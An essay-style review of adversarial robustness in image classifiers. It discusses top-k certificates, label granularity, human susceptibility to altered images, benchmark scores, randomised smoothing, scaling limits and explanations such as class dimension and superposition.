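A classifier can return its *k* highest-scoring labels instead of refusing to answer. The correct label then only has to stay on the list, which is easier than staying in first place because an attacker has to raise *k* other labels above it to remove it.

Suppose a picture of a cat scores 5 for "cat", 4.8 for "lynx", 4.5 for "fox" and 3 for "dog", with everything else far below, and every score has a Lipschitz bound of 1. A change of size *r* can lower the score for "cat" by at most *r* and raise the others by at most *r*. "Lynx" could tie with "cat" after a change of 0.1, so the guaranteed radius for a single label is 0.1. "Cat" is guaranteed to stay among the top two labels up to 0.25, and among the top three up to 1.0. Longer lists help most when a picture has a few close rivals and a wide gap after them. They don't help a system that must eventually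 choose between "cat" and "lynx", and a small change to a picture near a boundary can still change the list.

Finer labels can also help when the classifier still reports only two classes. With 50 signals of length 1 per class, all at right angles to one another, as in the experiments by Singla and colleagues, the best flat boundary gives a robust radius of only 0.1, though 0.707 is possible. A classifier can reach 0.707 if each of the 100 signals has its own label. It takes the dot product of a new signal with each known one, picks the label with the highest result, and reports that label's class. Every signal is √2 from every other, and the boundary between any two labels lies halfway, so the radius is 0.707.

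The scores are still simple weighted sums. With only two labels, a single sum has to combine evidence from all 100 signals, so an attacker can exploit many small contributions at once. With 100 labels, each sum needs to recognise only one signal. The calculation assumes ideal weights, so it shows what finer labels make possible but not what training would find. It also merges the 100 labels back into two classes at the end, so it ignores mistakes within a class. Those mistakes matter if the user needs to know which of the 50 signals in a class was present.

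Turnbull and Čevora's advice to label everything in the training pictures makes sense where single labels conflict. Two nearly identical photographs of the same cat and dog might be labelled "cat" and "dog". If the photographs are 0.02 apart, no classifier can agree with both labels and guarantee that its answer stays the same within a radius of more than 0.01 around each. Labelling both photographs "cat and dog" removes the conflict.

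However, such conflicts can't explain much of the instability on CIFAR-10. Pictures with different labels in that dataset are almost always much further apart than 0.02, yet ordinary networks are still fragile.

Exhaustive labelling also creates more boundaries. A classifier that answers yes or no for 100 kinds of object has 100 boundaries, and an attacker may need to cross only one. If each answer is vulnerable for 1% of pictures, and these vulnerabilities are independent, 63% of pictures have at least one vulnerable answer. The complete list may therefore become easier to corrupt even if each answer becomes more reliable. Turnbull and Čevora report no experiment that tests their advice.

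### When the picture doesn't settle the answer

Turnbull and Čevora's third cause is that a picture is not the object it shows, which they illustrate with René Magritte's painting of a pipe, whose caption says it is not a pipe. This difference limits accuracy, but it isn't instability. If a traffic light and a person holding up a photograph of one produce exactly the same pixels, a classifier gives both scenes the same label and is wrong about one of them. The error occurs without anyone altering the picture, and the classifier may give every similar picture the same label.

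The same problem arises in reconstruction, where researchers have measured it. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) considers all the realistic pictures that could have produced a given set of measurements. If two of them are a distance *D* apart, any method that returns a single picture is wrong by at least *D*/2 for one of them. This part of the error comes from the scanner and the range of possible patients, so no improvement to the network can remove it. More stability can also cause more mistakes where information is missing. The paper proves that a method that is too stable will insert small false details, because it gives nearly the same reconstruction for patients who differ.

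Ambiguity does lead to instability when two scenes look almost the same but need different labels. A classifier must then either change its answer in response to a tiny change in the image or get one of the scenes wrong. This is the classification version of the scans with and without a tumour, and it partly supports Turnbull and Čevora's third cause for borderline pictures.

Missing information doesn't explain the typical adversarial example, as the paper's own opening pictures show. One shows a real assault rifle disguised as a toy. A person who saw only the photograph could easily make the same mistake, and knowing more about the scene would help. The other shows a pig, which a network labels an airliner after a pattern scaled to 0.005 of its strength is added to the photograph. The altered photograph still plainly shows a pig, so it contains all the information needed for the right answer,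 but the network doesn't use that information well.

Turnbull and Čevora recommend supplying context, such as the object's size or surroundings, partly because it would remove symmetries from the task. Removing symmetries doesn't help in itself, because more shifted copies don't bring the boundary any closer, but context can help more directly by adding evidence that the attacker doesn't control. Suppose we measure a classifier's evidence in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "pig" and "airliner". The picture contributes +3, which corresponds to 95% for "pig", and an attack can lower this by 6, leaving 5%. If the classifier is also given the camera's location, a barn, and this adds 4, the total after the attack is +1, or 73% for "pig".

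Including location in the calculation can also cause errors without an attack. If the pig has wandered onto a runway and the location contributes −4, the total is −1 and the classifier misclassifies a clear picture. An attacker who can fake the location also has another way to change the total.

Medical scans provide some evidence that people use context to resolve ambiguity. Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical study of software that reconstructs accelerated MRI scans. New artefacts appeared in 84.8% of the accelerated scans. In two patients, these could have been mistaken for signs of disease, but other scans from the same examinations confirmed that there were no lesions.

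Networks don't necessarily benefit from extra information. When Antun and colleagues gave reconstruction networks more measurements than the networks had trained on, three of them produced worse output, whereas conventional methods typically improve with more measurements. A designer who adds context to a classifier would therefore have to train it on that context, then attack the picture and the context together to find out whether the classifier had become more robust.

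## How far people and the best models resist

The proofs do not rule out a classifier that is stable on nearly every photograph, and human vision seems to be one. Turnbull and Čevora disagree. Under the heading "Humans are No Better", they show the well-known pictures of dogs that look like muffins or fried chicken and suggest that visual illusions are adversarial examples for people.

### Lookalikes and altered pictures

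The dog and the muffin are separate photographs, not slightly altered versions of the same one. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart in L2, according to *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023). That is about 21 times the largest change RobustBench allows for such pictures. Mistaking the dog for a muffin is an ordinary error on a hard picture. It shows that people have a decision boundary and find some photographs ambiguous, which nobody disputes.

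People also tend to hesitate over ambiguous pictures. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes an experiment with pictures made to lie on the boundaries between a network's classes. The more people disagreed about a picture, the longer they took to answer. The altered pig that a network labels an airliner is different because it still plainly looks like a pig. Turnbull and Čevora more or less concede this when they write that we sense a small change wouldn't make us relabel an obvious example. The relevant question is therefore whether a small change can make a person mislabel a clear photograph.

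### Attacks on people

Researchers can't calculate which change to an image would most mislead a human brain, the way they can for a network, so they show people images altered to fool networks.

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) describes image changes designed to fool ten networks at once, some of them fitted with a layer that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by flashes of random patterns, and chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". The attack changed pixel values by up to 32 brightness levels, which is eight times the RobustBench limit for ImageNet and enough to notice on the screen. As a control, the researchers added the same changes upside down. Flipping the changes keeps their strength but breaks their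 alignment with the picture, and the flipped changes fooled almost none of the networks.

People made more mistakes with the attack than with the control. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report an experiment with the same design and number of participants, and estimate the increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points. In another test, Elsayed and colleagues gave people two labels to choose from, both wrong. For example, the choices for an aeroplane altered towards "dog" might be "cat" and "dog". People picked the attacker's label more often than chance, so the attack did more than make the picture harder to recognise.

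The attacks generally didn't fool people who had time to look. In a version of the cat-or-dog test without a time limit, the error rate was 13.5% with the attack and 8.9% with the control. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that the change may cause some of the effect by covering useful parts of the picture. Elsayed and colleagues suggest two explanations for why time helps. The brain's many feedback connections may make people truly more robust, or people may be just as vulnerable, but to attacks that no one can find using networks without such connections.

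Veerabadran and colleagues then tried smaller changes, from 2 to 16 levels, with no time limit. In each of three experiments, nearly 400 people compared two altered versions of the same photograph. For example, they might be shown an omelette altered towards "cat" and the same omelette altered towards "truck", and asked which looked more like a cat. At two levels, they chose the version expected from the attack 52% of the time. A network that the researchers hadn't used to design the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. Assuming all other choices split evenly, the attack determined about 4% of the people's choices and 71% of the network's.

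With this many participants, the effect is well established, but it is small. When people were simply asked to name what a picture showed, they made few errors even at 16 levels. This isn't adversarial instability, because that requires the label to change. People seem to pick up some of the same patterns as networks but give them far less weight.

Gaziv and colleagues produced a much larger effect by designing the changes with networks trained to resist attack. Their participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine animal categories. The changes measured up to 30 in L2 norm, about five times the RobustBench limit. A change of 30, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 picture, shifts each color value by about 20 brightness levels.

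At this size, people no longer named the original animal in about 90% of their answers. When the researchers targeted a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes of the same size had almost no effect if they came from an ordinary network or from mixing in a photograph of the target animal. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference. Robust networks were still more fragile than people, who typically needed a change about twice as large for the same effect.

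The altered pictures contain recognisable features of the target animal, so it's unclear how many of these answers were mistakes. A dog with a frog's features drawn over it could reasonably be called a frog, just as a faint outline can add a parachute to a photograph. The experiment shows that moderate changes can alter what people see if someone finds the right direction, but not that invisible changes can.

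Other studies ask whether people can predict a network's answer. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that they often can, even for pictures that look like television static. But people can guess the network's answer without being fooled themselves. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found that agreement between people and networks was weak and seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour. It dropped to near chance once they controlled for the choice of pictures and answer options.

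None of these experiments rules out a small change that would fool an unhurried person. Gaziv and colleagues describe their results as lower bounds on human sensitivity, because the networks they used are imperfect models of the brain. But people have resisted every attack tried so far better than ordinary networks have. Changes of eight levels can defeat an ordinary network on every CIFAR-10 picture, while they only slightly shift people's choices between two strange options.

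### What robust networks score

The usual test for networks is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that RobustBench uses for its rankings. In 2024 Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues set a CIFAR-10 record of 73.71% at eight levels, up from about 71%, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. For ImageNet, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* gives scores at four levels for four networks on the same 1,000 pictures. The last column of the table shows the share of correct answers that survived the attack.

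| Network | Pictures | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 79% |
| Swin-L | ImageNet | 79.7% | 62.3% | 78% |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 78.8% | 60.1% | 76% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 74.7% | 49.7% | 67% |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 71.0% | 42.2% | 59% |

The ImageNet scores are based on only 1,000 pictures, so they could be off by about three points either way. Even so, the best networks keep most of their answers under attack. Claim 3 is that most natural images are unstable whatever the classifier. If these scores are right, that is false for these collections and attack sizes. Claim 4, that every network trained so far is unstable, still fits the evidence, because each of these networks fails on a large minority of pictures.

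*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods across 229 networks. In most cases, adversarial training also protected against random changes better than methods designed for that purpose, but it reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures.

### What a certificate proves

A robust accuracy of 73.71% means that four known attacks failed on that share of the pictures, and a better attack might succeed on some of them. A certificate removes this doubt because it is a proof that no change up to a stated size can alter the classifier's answer to a particular picture. The answer may still be wrong, and the proof covers only the distance measure it uses.

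One way to obtain certificates is randomised smoothing, which Salvatore and colleagues list among the notable defences. The classifier makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each one, and returns the label that the network gives most often. Suppose the noise in each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the network gives its favourite label to a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, where *p* is more than half. The answer then can't change within an L2 distance of

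$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here a share *p* of the bell curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(*p*) standard deviations above the mean. Moving the picture moves its whole cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, the boundary between labels is flat and at right angles to the movement, with a share *p* of the copies on the near side. That boundary is a distance *r* from the centre of the cloud, so more than half of the copies keep their label until the picture has moved that far.

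With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 99%, the radius is 1.16. Covering every eight-level change to a CIFAR-10 picture requires a radius of 1.74, which at the same σ means a *p* of about 99.975%. But noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical strength of 127 brightness levels, so the network must recognise pictures that the noise almost hides. Less noise makes the task easier but shrinks the radius. There is also a small chance that the certificate is wrong, because *p* is estimated from a sample of noisy copies.

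Guaranteed accuracies are much lower than measured ones. Leino and colleagues' classifier, which can abstain, had a guarantee for more than half of the CIFAR-10 pictures, but only against tiny changes. For changes that small, claim 3 is false on CIFAR-10 whatever attack anyone invents. For changes of eight levels, the evidence against the claim still depends on the attacks being close to the strongest possible.

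### The score worth aiming for

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far larger networks and more data could raise robust accuracy. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million adjustable weights on 5 million to 100 million artificial pictures, then fitted a formula for the remaining error under attack:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

*N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as *N* and *D* grow, but *E* does not. Better artificial pictures lower both *B* and *E*. With perfect artificial pictures, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Matching people would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

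That is a long extrapolation, since the whole study used a little over 10²² calculations. The study also covers only one family of networks and one training method. Within its range, though, the formula was useful in showing that earlier record networks were too large for the amount of data they trained on. A network with 79 million weights then reached 71.59%, about one percentage point more than an earlier network with 267 million weights and the same training budget.

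To find out why the curve might level off, the researchers looked at the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best network got wrong. Three team members and GPT-4, a language model that can read pictures, labelled them. On average, the three people labelled about 64% of them correctly. If they had also labelled the other 7,371 correctly, they would have scored 90.46% overall, close to the predicted ceiling.

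The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed what their label said. For 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. For example, the attack had turned a horse into something people also took for another animal. To score 100%, a classifier would have to call such a picture a horse.

These invalid pictures don't count as adversarial instability, because the attack changed what the picture shows. That leaves 1,902 pictures that people could still read. The network misclassifies 632 test pictures even without an attack, and some of those may be among the 1,902. So the known attacks expose real instability on between 12.7% and 19.0% of the test pictures.

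The human study is small, and the raters worked on the project. They also made some mistakes on the unaltered versions of the same pictures, which are only 32 pixels wide. The number of invalid pictures depends on the network under attack, since Gaziv and colleagues found that attacks on ordinary networks barely affect people. The 90% ceiling therefore isn't a fixed property of CIFAR-10, but it does show that an eight-level change can't be treated as "too small to notice" for some pictures of this size.

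Robust networks can share some mistakes with people and still draw their category boundaries in different places. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* describes a test with 1,008 artificial pictures. The researchers tuned each picture so that two robust networks gave it different labels, such as "lion" and "golden retriever". Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

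Each of the four networks matched people's answers about half the time. The average had to be 50%, because whenever one network of a pair matches a person, the other doesn't, but a single network could have done better. None clearly did, although people largely agreed with one another. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that had played no part in making the pictures. They matched a person's answer 67.3% of the time, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time. So a network can be stable under small changes and still sort pictures differently from people.

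### How much of image space a class takes up

Salvatore and colleagues think that ordinary networks are fragile because each class takes up far too much of image space. They start with random static and change it step by step until the network is more than 90% sure that it shows a cat, for example. After repeating this many times, they measure how many directions the resulting pictures vary in, using the participation ratio:

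$$d=\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Each λ is the variance of the pictures along one of their main directions. If the pictures vary equally in *k* directions and not at all in the others, *d* is *k*. If the variances are 9, 1, 1 and 1, *d* is only 1.7, because most of the variance is in one direction.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the ratio is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while for real pictures of one class it is about 10. On ImageNet, the ratio is over 130,000 for an ordinary network and about 20 for real pictures. The estimate of roughly 20 independent ways to vary comes from another method, which compares distances between neighbouring pictures and gives at least 500 for the CIFAR-10 network. CLIP, the model trained on pictures with captions, accepts as wide a range of static for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

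A simple model shows why this might matter. It treats a class as an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that extends in *d* of the *D* dimensions and has a random centre in the cube. The average squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\left\{0,\sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}}-R\right\}^2$$

The squared distance between two random points is 1/6 per dimension. The first term counts only the dimensions that the ellipsoid doesn't extend into, because it can't get closer to the picture in those. The second term is the distance that remains in the dimensions it does extend into if its typical radius *R* is too short. In the paper's example, as *d* rises from near zero to 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50, so the L2 distance falls from about 22 to about 7.

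The model correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. On CIFAR-10, an attack that changes each color value by at most eight levels out of 255 has an L2 size of at most 1.74. That is a quarter of the shortest distance in the example, yet the attack fools the ordinary network every time.

The measurements on 18 networks fit the prediction that more robust networks have classes of lower dimension, and the same relationship holds on ImageNet. The most robust networks have a measured dimension of about 250, still far above that of real pictures. In a few of their classes, where the dimension is between 80 and 140, the search that starts from static produces recognisable horses, dogs and deer.

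This correlation doesn't show that high dimension causes fragility. None of the networks was trained to have low-dimensional classes, so adversarial training may produce both the low dimension and the robustness. The way dimension is measured also links it to fragility. If a class lies very close to random static, the search stops almost at once, and the pictures it collects are still essentially static, which varies about equally in all 3,072 dimensions. A high measured dimension may therefore be a result of the class being close to static, rather than the cause.

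One of the 18 networks reaches a robust accuracy of 43.21% even though its classes have measured dimensions between 1,397 and 3,016, so a high dimension doesn't rule out robustness. A better test would be to train networks to have low-dimensional classes without showing them any attacked pictures, then measure whether they become more robust.

*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* describes a similar experiment with a different target. The researchers trained networks to classify pictures while also matching activity recorded in the human visual system. Networks became more robust when they matched areas further along the visual pathway. Because the researchers changed the training themselves, the experiment is better evidence about causes than a comparison of existing networks, but it doesn't isolate the effect of dimension.

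### A rival explanation

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) look for the cause in superposition, where a network represents more features than it has units, so the features have to overlap. Few features are active in a typical picture, so the overlaps usually do little harm. But an attacker can slightly activate many features at once, and their small effects on one target feature add up.

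Their toy network squeezes 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructs them. If the features share the units evenly, a short calculation shows that an attacker who makes an input change of size 1 can shift a reconstructed feature by up to √(100/20), or about 2.2, before the network's final correction for small errors. The limit would be 1 if the features didn't overlap.

Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition affects fragility and whether training networks to resist attack affects superposition. When they made features rarer in the training data, their toy networks used more superposition and mostly became more fragile. When they trained the networks to resist attack, superposition fell. Nobody yet has a way to change superposition directly in a real network, so in ResNet-18 they could test only the effect of training, and they had to estimate superposition indirectly. The internal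 activity of robust versions was easier to break down into separate features, which suggests less superposition.

This account and the one about dimension could both be true, since overlapping features may be why a classifier mistakes static for a cat. The toy network has no labels or shifted pictures, so it can be fragile without either of the causes that Turnbull and Čevora put first.

### Limiting access

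Turnbull and Čevora advise limiting attackers' access, but they assume that an attack needs either the system itself or many queries. Attacks can transfer from one network to another, so an attacker can design a change on their own networks and submit only the finished picture.

Elsayed and colleagues tested their changes on two networks they hadn't used to design them, one of which had some adversarial training. The changes were large, at 32 to 40 levels, and succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time. Veerabadran and colleagues' two-level attack also worked on a network that wasn't used to design it, although swaying a choice between two versions of a picture is easier than changing a label.

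Limits on the number of attempts stop attackers from refining a picture by trial and error, and a transferred attack is usually weaker than one designed for the target. But a few attempts may be enough. If each prepared picture has a 57% chance of working and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of three works is 92%.
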